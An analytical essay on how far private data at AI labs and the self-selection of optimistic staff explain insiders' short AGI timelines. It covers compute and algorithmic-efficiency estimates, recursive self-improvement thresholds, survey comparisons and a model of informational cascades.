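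### What a lab can largely answer

A lab knows how much compute it used for each model and how much each model improved on the last, so it can work out what it currently gains from extra pretraining or reinforcement learning. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public evidence on both in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found little. There is little public data on the training compute of models since 2024, and labs have not published most of their scaling laws for reinforcement learning.

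This gap made Claude Mythos Preview hard to interpret. On Anthropic's benchmark index, the model seemed to represent six months of progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations. The result might be a fluke, Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not keep repeating, its models might have learned general skills in planning and error correction, or AI might have made its researchers much faster. Todd favoured the first two, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. The choice of explanation changes his timeline by about two years, because he expected something like AGI in three to four years if the old trend continued and in one to two if progress had accelerated.

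Anthropic's staff could look up the training compute. METR later saw the figures too, which ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the year's acceleration.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic improvement depend on the same figures. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a developer can reach the same level of capability with half the compute. Outsiders usually estimate it by taking the total improvement in models and removing the part that extra compute explains, so an error in their compute figure also makes their efficiency estimate wrong. Suppose a year's progress is as large as a twelvefold increase in compute would have produced with unchanged methods. If the lab's training compute grew fourfold, its methods became three times as efficient, but if compute grew only 1.2-fold, they became ten times as efficient.

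Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency, and these differ widely. For pretraining alone, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate a gain of 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for frontier ones, while Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate 3 times. For the whole training process, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5 times a year and Anson Ho (2026) estimates 10 times. A lab improving 3.5 times a year would need about 22 months to make the gains it would make in 12 months at 10 times a year.

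METR could see Anthropic's own history of these gains, but even a lab would need a lot of compute to measure them exactly. Gundlach and colleagues found that new methods help large models more than small ones. If that's right, the cleanest test is to train a very large model with outdated methods, and few labs would spare the chips.

Labs also know whether they are running short of training data. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) criticised a forecast of AGI by 2027 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Kannegieter wrote that high-quality public data could run out around 2028, and that Aschenbrenner had addressed this concern partly by assuring readers that insiders were optimistic. Kannegieter conceded that non-disclosure agreements might be hiding the real answers, and asked the labs to publish those answers.

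Two years later, Cunningham and colleagues still found hardly any estimates of what labs spend on data. Outside researchers also disagree about how much data matters. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of text. Ho and colleagues think new methods mostly let models get more out of the data they have, which would make a data shortage less likely. A lab can check how much unused data it has, what more data would cost, and whether its models still improve when they train on text that other models wrote. METR tentatively found no sign of a data shortage at Anthropic.

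### What a lab can partly answer

Even if AI systems could do the work of thousands of researchers, there might not be enough chips to test their ideas. Experiments already use most of a lab's research compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of its models.

It therefore matters how well extra research labour can make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive. A lab could give its teams random amounts of each and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

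These methods work best for conditions close to today's. Two invented rules for the speed of research illustrate this. Both assume that AI multiplies the available labour by s while compute stays fixed. Speed is the square root of s under the flexible rule, and 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s) under the rigid rule, which can never exceed 2.

| Increase in research labour | Speed of research, flexible rule | Speed of research, rigid rule |
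|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 2.0 |

If a lab doubled its research labour, its output would rise by 41% under one rule and 33% under the other. That difference would be hard to detect because nobody can measure research output precisely. But for a hundredfold increase, which is closer to what automated research would mean, the two results differ by a factor of five.

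Speed-ups also may not compound, because each round of improvements may achieve less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether there would be "self-sustaining acceleration", their term for progress that keeps accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. This is a stricter standard than the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, where compute was still growing.

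In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes the return 1. They set the last number at 6.5, meaning that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

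They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, when nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, each point multiplies their productivity by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Even if researchers were four times as productive, Greenblatt's rule implies that research would be only 2.1 times as fast, a gain of about 5% per point.

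However, the 15% threshold depends on the disputed growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. With the other values unchanged, the estimates above give very different thresholds:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
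| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point is well below the threshold if efficiency triples each year, but above it if efficiency grows tenfold, in which case acceleration would already sustain itself. A lab has a much better idea than outsiders of how fast its efficiency is growing. It could also refine the 9% estimate, for example by giving some staff a newer model before others and comparing their work. Kwa similarly thinks Anthropic could use internal data to help determine whether its extra code is worth as much as the old code.

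None of this would show how long a self-sustaining acceleration would last. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, but no improvement to it could cut the total by more than half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

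*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest but can reach only the low fruit. Outsiders can study this on a small scale with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1%. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve an already highly optimised version, and they contributed little. A lab can watch for the same pattern in its own training methods, but it can't count the easy improvements that nobody has found yet.

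In a note published by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped develop the model, call its calibration very loose. They say the most uncertain part is how much algorithmic progress would speed up as AI becomes more capable. They considered several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out and found none of the evidence overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

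Outsiders can follow part of a lab's compute roadmap, its plan for getting and using chips. Satellite photographs and building permits show new data centres, and suppliers' accounts give some idea of chip sales. Epoch AI uses such data to estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

This tells outsiders little about how a lab will divide its chips. The lab knows when it expects each new batch to be ready, how much capacity its customers need and how large it wants the next training run to be. It also knows the terms of its contracts, including any orders it could cancel or bring forward. Outsiders could know a lab's total compute exactly and still not know whether the next big run will use 10% or 30% of it. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that threefold difference in training compute adds about 7 points on the Epoch index (6.5 × ln 3). Anthropic gained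 13.6 points a year on its own version of the index before Mythos, so the difference is roughly half a year of progress.

Labs can also change how they use their chips much faster than anyone can build a data centre. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from about $150 in July to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had just got access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

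Labs rarely make such disclosures. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of their research budgets labs spend on running AI for research, though METR was able to examine that share at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they allocate their compute, and that governments develop ways to collect these figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

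But a roadmap is only a plan. Labs fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, so they could have to spend less if investors became less willing to fund them. Local opposition can also delay data centres. Developers cancelled at least 20 American projects because of it in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

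### What lab data leaves open

A lab employee may hear of a late chip delivery or a cancelled data center site before the public does. That helps in forecasting next year's compute, but whether chip factories and power grids can meet demand in 2030 depends on companies and officials whose plans the lab can't see either.

Employees may also know whether their own executives are serious about slowing down, but not whether anyone else will slow down. The Indian Express reported that when Dario Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A government could also impose a pause that no lab wanted.

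Private data is also of limited use for forecasting the abilities of models not yet trained, because scaling curves predict loss better than abilities and cannot account for a method invented in 2028.

Labs do have evidence about whether skill at checkable tasks currently carries over to open-ended work, so this question is harder to classify. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which most of the economy needs. AI could speed up its own development through narrow capabilities while improving slowly at everything else. They think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, though a narrow system might discover a method that makes it broadly capable, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

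Labs have published mixed test results. On optimisation problems, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions, which require more judgement. Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

A lab can measure how far skills have carried over, but not how far they eventually will. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that a junior programmer who can complete a task of several weeks doesn't automatically know how to plan a project of several years. If a project takes a year to succeed or fail, the lab also has to wait a year to find out whether its AI made good decisions. Kannegieter adds that experts leave much of what they know unwritten, so a lab may have nothing to train or test its models on.

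Adoption depends on customers. Labs can see how much companies use their models, but usually not whether the companies produce more as a result. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. For forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, such surveys may be more useful than a lab's benchmark scores. Slow adoption could also delay the technology by leaving labs with less money for chips.

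No data can settle what counts as AGI, because that is a choice of definition. The same is true of recursive self-improvement. METR's note points out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no humans. Two employees could therefore read the same internal report, disagree about whether recursive self-improvement had begun, and both be right by their own definitions.

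### How much perfect access would narrow a forecast

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the date of AGI has a standard deviation of five years, and therefore a variance of 25, the square of five. If the forecaster's sources of uncertainty are independent, their variances add up to this total. Suppose questions that lab data can answer contribute 10 of the 25, or 40%, and everything else contributes 15. Perfect access to lab data would remove the 10, but the standard deviation would fall only about 23%, to √15, or 3.9 years.

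| Share of variance that lab data can remove | Standard deviation left | Reduction | Typical shift in the central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 years | 11% | 2.2 years |
| 40% | 3.9 years | 23% | 3.2 years |
| 75% | 2.5 years | 50% | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.6 years | 68% | 4.7 years |

The last column shows that the answers would also move the centre of the forecast, typically by √10, or 3.2, years in the 40% case. An insider with perfect data could therefore have good reason to expect AGI three years earlier or later than a sensible outsider does, and still be almost as uncertain about the date.

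Private lab data explains a larger share of the uncertainty in forecasts one or two years ahead. Much of the progress in that time will come from models that labs are already training or planning, on chips they have already installed or ordered. New laws and power stations usually take longer. If lab data accounts for 75% of the variance in how capable the best internal model will be next year, perfect access to that data halves the forecast's standard deviation. The share is probably smaller for the date when the public can use that model, because a company may hold it back for safety reasons or a government may intervene. It is smaller still for AGI in the 2030s, which could depend on methods that no lab has tried.

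Real insiders don't have full access even to their own company's data. In the 40% case, if an employee can answer half of what lab data could, the share is 20% and the standard deviation falls by 11%.

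## Self-selection: people who expect AGI soon choose to work at AI labs

Good private data could reasonably move an insider's AGI forecast by about three years. But a selection effect could make lab staff's forecasts differ from outsiders' by at least that much even without private data, because people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to take jobs at labs.

Self-selection happens before an employee's first day, so it is separate from financial incentives and from later changes of mind, whether those come from internal results or from agreeing with colleagues. If a researcher predicted "AGI by 2032" as a student and still does as an employee with shares, the shares did not produce her forecast. Money can still strengthen the selection, since a person who expects AGI soon will probably value a lab's shares more highly and be more willing to accept its offer.

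### How hiring alone can produce agreement

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI within ten years. A lab hires 20% of those 200 (40 people) and 2% of the other 800 (16 people). About 71% of its staff (40 of 56) then expect AGI within ten years, compared with 20% of the whole field, even though nobody at the lab has seen any private data.

The share of believers inside the lab depends on how much likelier they are to join than other researchers. This field has 200 believers and 800 non-believers, so the odds that a researcher is a believer are 0.25. Believers are ten times as likely to join, so the odds inside the lab are 2.5, which means 71% of its researchers are believers.

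| How much likelier believers are to join | Share of the lab that expects AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 20% |
| 2 times | 33% |
| 5 times | 56% |
| 10 times | 71% |
| 20 times | 83% |

The lab would have the same 71% whether AGI was five years away or fifty, so the figure should not change an outsider's timeline. A higher figure might contain some information, but outsiders would struggle to interpret it because they don't know how much more likely believers are to join. If a poll found that 80% of the staff expected AGI within ten years, five of the 16 sceptics might have changed their minds after seeing internal results, or believers might have been 16 times as likely as sceptics to join, instead of ten times.

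Self-selection can make a lab's average estimate too short even if every researcher is reasonable and honest. Suppose AGI is really 20 years away, and five researchers estimate 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years. Their average is right. If only the first two find the prospect exciting enough to join a lab, the lab's average is 12.5 years.

### Two decades between AGI researchers and their colleagues

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, is the best-known attempt to measure this effect. It uses public predictions of human-level AI collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The data predate most of today's frontier labs and cover people who worked on AGI in general.

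AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median predicted date for each group. Each person's date is the first year in which they seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The first two rows differ by 18 years, which is the gap of roughly two decades that people usually quote. The gap was only about five years among the most optimistic members of each group, and at least 60 among the least optimistic. The samples are small, and people made the predictions over at least 12 years. The person who sorted the predictors into groups probably knew some of their predictions beforehand.

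In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) considered two explanations besides selection. AGI researchers might be overoptimistic about their own projects, as people generally are, or they might have learned something from their work that others had not yet heard about. She found it hard to imagine that selection played no part. She then compared the predicted dates with the pattern each explanation would suggest. Overoptimism might shorten everyone's estimate by the same fraction, selection should make the AGI researchers look like the most optimistic part of the wider field, and expertise might produce a narrower range of dates. All three roughly fitted the data, so she could not choose between them.

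AI Impacts put a rough upper limit on the bias from selection. AGI researchers predict dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers do. Overoptimism and selection both make their dates earlier, so selection alone probably accounts for at most two decades. The gap between AI researchers and everyone else could add several more decades, but that figure depends on six people. An older survey by the Future of Humanity Institute found little difference between the predictions of computer scientists and other academics.

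The limit could be too low if expertise leads people to expect AGI later. People who try to build AGI might learn how hard it is and move their forecasts ten years later. Selection would then have to make forecasts 28 years earlier to leave an 18-year gap.

Some of the gap must also come from the people who stayed out of AGI research, because that group is more pessimistic on average once the optimists have left. AI Impacts thinks this part is small because the remaining group is much larger than the group that left. In the invented example, the lab's figure is 51 points higher than the whole field's, and the outsiders' figure is only 3 points lower.

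### Industry and academia in newer surveys

If labs attract people who expect AGI soon, people in the AI industry should expect faster progress than academics do. Recent surveys have found little sign of this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Differences between the groups were small and rarely statistically significant. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 employees of AI companies along with economists and policy researchers, and found much more disagreement within the groups than between them.

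These results are evidence against a strong selection effect across the whole industry, but weaker evidence about frontier labs. Only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Suppose 71% of those 20 expected AGI within ten years, and 20% of everyone else did. Then 33% of the industry group would expect it, and samples of this size would fail to distinguish 33% from 20% about half the time.

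Lab staff were also less likely to respond. They made up 18% of the people Murphy and colleagues invited but 8% of those who responded. Giving more weight to the lab staff who responded hardly changed the results. However, weighting can't correct for differences between the lab staff who responded and those who didn't. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed a survey that took eight hours on average. An engineer who thinks AI will automate her job next year may be less willing to spend a working day on a survey.

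Forecasts differ much more between two groups that did not require lab access. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 published researchers in 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes volunteers, most with some experience in AI, who made forecasts for 2025. Half expected the same milestone by 2030.

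That is a gap of 17 years, almost as large as in the MIRI data. Some of it is explained by the volunteers answering later, because expectations were changing quickly. Many volunteers had probably also thought harder about the question than the published researchers, only 7.6% of whom said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. But people who expect a lot of AI progress are also likely to be the ones who volunteer to forecast it.

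Group comparisons of this kind are fragile. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely the milestone was by certain years, and asked others in which year it would reach certain probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away, so the wording made about as much difference as working on AGI seemed to. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also expected the milestone significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, and this is unlikely to reflect private information.

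### Promotion, departures and moves between labs

Promotion, like hiring, probably favors people who expect AGI soon, and the public hears most from the staff who are promoted. Someone who argued for training larger models and turned out to be right has a good chance of running a team. People with strong convictions are also well suited to raising billions of dollars. A lab that promotes managers for estimating projects accurately would partly offset this effect.

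People who expect AI soon may also be more likely to talk about timelines in public. AI Impacts gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect AI in different decades of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The others will write about something else, and nobody will record that they disagreed.

Each filter multiplies the odds again. Suppose that believers at the lab in the example are three times as likely to reach a senior position, and that senior believers are twice as likely as senior sceptics to give public forecasts:

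| Group | Odds of being a believer | Share of believers |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 0.25 | 20% |
| Lab staff | 2.5 | 71% |
| Senior staff | 7.5 | 88% |
| Senior staff who give public forecasts | 15 | 94% |

Self-selection would help explain why the forecasts of ordinary industry respondents resemble those of academics while the forecasts of the best-known insiders don't. Murphy and colleagues note that lab leaders have predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. The average expert on the panel gave only a 23% chance to the scenario closest to those claims. The leaders may also have better information or stronger incentives, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

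Departures can make a lab's staff more or less bullish on average. They become more bullish if someone who joined with high hopes finds the work dull and goes back to a university, and less bullish if someone becomes convinced that AGI is close and dangerous and resigns in protest. Losing a sceptic shifts the average more than losing a believer, because there are fewer sceptics. If eight of the 16 sceptics leave, the share of believers rises from 71% to 83%, but if eight of the 40 believers leave instead, it falls only to 67%.

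Former employees are therefore worth asking, especially those who left because internal results disappointed them. A survey of current staff would miss these people, even though private data changed their minds. Some former employees, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, remain very bullish.

Moves between labs don't change the industry average but can make individual labs look more or less confident. If two labs each have 40 believers among 56 staff, and ten believers from one swap jobs with ten sceptics from the other, the shares become 89% and 54%. An outsider who listens mainly to the lab with 89% will overestimate how many insiders expect AGI soon. Even before the swap, when both labs were at 71%, their agreement was not independent confirmation, because they had recruited from the same field in the same way.

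### The believers may have been right

A defender of the labs could accept that their employees are self-selected and still argue that outsiders should listen to them. Many early employees joined because they had concluded from public results that larger models would keep improving, and they were right. If people with good judgement were more likely to reach that conclusion, then the labs selected for good judgement by hiring people who had reached it.

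Suppose that, in the invented example, 250 of the 1,000 researchers read the evidence carefully, and half of them expect AGI within ten years, compared with 10% of the others. There would still be 200 believers, but with the same hiring rates, careful readers would make up 49% of the lab and only 25% of the field. The lab's opinion would then deserve extra weight even without private data.

But if only 10% of the careful readers were believers, and the other 175 believers were careless, careful readers would make up just 17% of the lab. Whether selection improved or worsened the lab's judgement depends on whether belief in AGI was the sensible reading of the evidence, which is the point in dispute. The defender needs evidence from outside the example, such as a record of past predictions.

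The record since 2022 favours people who expect AGI soon. 80,000 Hours writes that published AI researchers have been too pessimistic and, for instance, underestimated how soon AI would write simple Python code. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a newer example, from a later survey of the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

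The longer record supports optimists less. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from a similar 2016 survey and found that the expected date had moved later for 15 of them.

It is still too early to say which of the two groups AI Impacts compared was biased. The AGI researchers' median of 2033 is close to the forecasting site Metaculus's 2025 median of 2031, as reported by Grace and colleagues. The other researchers' median of 2051 is almost the same as the Forecasting Research Institute's, whose median expert expected AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century. The two modern forecasts define AGI differently, so neither settles the matter.

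### From scaling to AGI

Being right about scaling also gives only limited support to a forecast of AGI, which depends on much besides whether larger models keep improving.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that an early believer in scaling has real foresight. People with foresight had an 80% chance of being right about scaling, and others had a 40% chance. Once scaling works, the chance that this believer has foresight rises to 67%. Now suppose foresight partly carries over to AGI, so that people with it have a 60% chance of getting the date roughly right and others have a 30% chance. The success of scaling should then raise the outsider's confidence in the believer's AGI forecast from 45% to 50%.

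Even though foresight doubles a person's accuracy on both questions, one success adds only five points. Thousands of lab employees share that success, but this adds little because they all made the same bet. A series of correct predictions on different subjects would be far more convincing.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that experts necessarily lack a track record in forecasting AGI, which makes their forecasts hard to calibrate. Murphy and colleagues pay panelists for accuracy and ask about dates from 2025 onwards, so they can later check whether those whose short-term forecasts were accurate hold particular views about the long term.

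Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they earned the title mostly by making accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments, not by holding any belief about AI. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, three years before the experts'. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 almost twice as much as the experts had. So they had moved towards the labs' view, but their median date was still about two decades later than the lab leaders' dates. However, the Institute's definition of AGI is demanding, and superforecasters know less than lab staff about how models work.

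### Forecasts from before and after joining

To separate selection from information, a researcher would need to ask people for their timelines when a lab offers them a job, and again a year later. People who declined the offer would make a good comparison group. Suppose both groups start with a median of 2033, and a year later the median is 2030 for those who joined and 2032 for those who declined. Public news probably explains one year of the joiners' three-year change. The other two years came from something inside the lab, which could be its results, the shares it gives employees or the opinions of colleagues. Comparing employees who have access to restricted results with colleagues who don't would help separate the effect of the results from the other influences.

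The evidence so far is much rougher. The lab employees who told Buck Shlegeris how access had changed their views were talking about misalignment, not timelines. METR's change of mind suggests Anthropic's data were informative about the pace of research, but it does not show how much of the staff's confidence about AGI came from those data.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has part of the right design, because it asks the same people repeatedly and records where they work when they enrol. If panelists later move to a frontier lab, the Institute could compare their forecasts from before and after. But the panel is probably too small to include enough of these moves. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question about AI's impact twice, the Institute found that 74% changed their answer by no more than one point on the scale, and shifts among a handful of people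 who changed jobs would be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift. Researchers who published a dated forecast before joining a lab could add some cases, though people who publish forecasts are an unusual group.

Outsiders can also track changes in what long-serving employees expect. Selection can explain why these people had short timelines when they arrived, but not why their timelines became shorter still. To suggest inside knowledge, the change has to be larger than the one among outsiders. Between 2022 and 2023, the published researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues brought their forecast forward by 13 years in response to public events. If recent breakthroughs really did shock researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, as Mills reported in Axios, selection does not explain that either, because people who joined expecting rapid progress should have been harder to shock.

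## Correlated judgement and informational cascades inside a lab

An employee whose AGI forecast gets shorter after a year at a lab may have learned something from the lab's results or may have picked up colleagues' views. In both cases, an outsider sees many well-informed people giving similar dates. Their agreement is stronger evidence about timelines if it comes from the results than if it comes from picking up each other's views.

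### Three reasons why colleagues agree

Colleagues may agree on a timeline because they have seen the same evidence, such as a training curve that convinced all of them. They may also imitate each other. A new employee who has not seen the curve can reasonably assume that longer-serving colleagues know more than she does, and adopt their timeline. Social pressure may also hide disagreement, as when an engineer doubts the usual timeline but keeps quiet to stay on good terms with his team.

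The employees' agreement is informative only because of the evidence they share, and an outsider can count that evidence only once. If lab data has a likelihood ratio of 4, it raises an outsider's probability from 25% to 57%. If three employees each describe the same data and the outsider multiplies the odds by 4 each time, the probability wrongly rises to 96%. The second and third accounts help a little, because they make it less likely that the first employee misread the data, but they add no new data.

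A new employee who copies a better-informed colleague's forecast probably improves her own, but an outsider learns nothing from it beyond what the colleague's forecast already showed. Social pressure does more damage than this kind of copying, because it can keep an engineer from voicing doubts based on evidence that nobody else has.

### How many independent opinions a lab holds

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent opinions. Let n people make forecasts with equally large errors on average, and let r be the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. An r of 0 means that one person's error says nothing about another's, and an r of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The variance of the group's average forecast is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one person's. Independent forecasters would need only this many people to do equally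 well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 employees and an r of 0.3, the result is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3.

| Average correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If employees' judgements have a correlation of r, polling more of them can't raise the effective number of independent judgements above 1/r. At a correlation of 0.3, a poll of ten employees already provides most of the information that a poll of the whole lab would.

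Adding people from a second lab provides more independent information than adding more people from the first, provided that errors are less correlated between labs than within them. If the correlation is 0.3 within each lab and 0.2 between them, 2,000 people split evenly between the two labs are equivalent to 4.0 independent opinions, compared with 3.3 for 2,000 people at one lab.

The formula counts opinions but doesn't account for their accuracy. Suppose a typical insider's forecast is off by four years and a typical outsider's by six, but the correlation is 0.3 among insiders and 0.1 among outsiders. The average of 1,000 insiders would be off by about 2.2 years and that of 1,000 outsiders by about 1.9, so the outsiders would do slightly better despite being less informed. But outsiders read the same news and the same few well-known forecasts. If their correlation is also 0.3, their average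 would be off by about 3.3 years, much worse than the insiders' 2.2.

These correlations are invented, and no lab has published a real one. Measuring r would take many questions with known answers, because a single outcome can't show whether two people usually err together.

### How a cascade starts

Imitation can produce complete agreement even when everyone is rational and wants only to be right. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed this with a model of people who choose one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what the people before them chose, but not why.

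In a version of their model set in an AI lab, employees take turns saying whether AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028. Each employee starts at even odds and has private evidence that points to the correct answer 75% of the time.

1. The first employee has only her own evidence, so she gives the answer it favours. Say she answers yes.
2. The second employee can tell from her answer what her evidence was. If his own evidence also favours yes, he answers yes. If it favours no, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.
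3. Suppose that he answers yes too, but the third employee's evidence favours no. The first yes multiplies her odds by 3 (75/25). The second multiplies them by only 1.4, because he may have tossed a coin: he would say yes 87.5% of the time if the true answer were yes, and 62.5% if it were no. Her own evidence divides the odds by 3. That leaves odds of 1.4 to 1, or 58%, so she answers yes against her own evidence.
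4. The fourth employee knows that the third would have said yes whatever her evidence was. Her answer teaches him nothing, which puts him in exactly the position she was in. He also answers yes, and so does everybody after him.

This is an informational cascade. If the first two employees had disagreed, their answers would have cancelled out, and the third would have been in the same position as the first. But whatever the quality of the evidence, the chance that no cascade has started after ten employees have answered is below 0.1%.

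A thousand employees who all answer yes in this way reveal the evidence of about two people. An outsider who knew how they reached their answers should multiply the odds on yes by 3 × 1.4, or 4.2, which is not much more than the 3 for the first employee's answer alone.

### How often a cascade is wrong

With evidence that is 75% accurate, the cascade settles on the wrong answer about 19% of the time. That is only slightly better than one employee alone, who is wrong 25% of the time. The lab would do far better if a few employees showed each other their evidence and went with the majority:

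| Accuracy of each person's evidence | One person is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of 11 people who pool evidence is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 75% | 25% | 19% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | Less than 0.1% |

People who speak first have too much influence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person goes first and the others know this person is the best informed, the second person ignores their own evidence and a cascade starts at once. This happens even if the first person is only slightly better informed. A lab may therefore learn less from everyone else when the chief scientist opens a meeting with their timeline than when the chief scientist speaks last.

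The model exaggerates the problem in one respect, because its employees can only say yes or no. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite Lee's finding that people generally converge on the right choice if they can choose from a continuous range. If a disappointing experiment moves an employee's median from 2029 to 2031, telling colleagues the new date passes on some of her evidence, which she would not do by saying only that she still has "short timelines".

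### How a cascade breaks

A cascade is fragile because it rests on little evidence. Suppose 500 employees have answered yes when an outside group publishes a result that favours no. The result is 70% reliable, so it is weaker than any one employee's private evidence, but it lowers the odds on yes from 4.2 to 1.8. An employee whose own evidence favours no now divides 1.8 by 3, gets 0.6, and answers no, while one whose evidence favours yes still answers yes. Their answers are informative again, and the lab could soon move to the opposite view.

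More public evidence makes a lasting mistake less likely. With private evidence that is 75% accurate, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time if nothing is published. An average of one public release per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

Their examples of sudden reversals include a New Mexico village where growers adopted a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, after the villagers decided it tasted worse.

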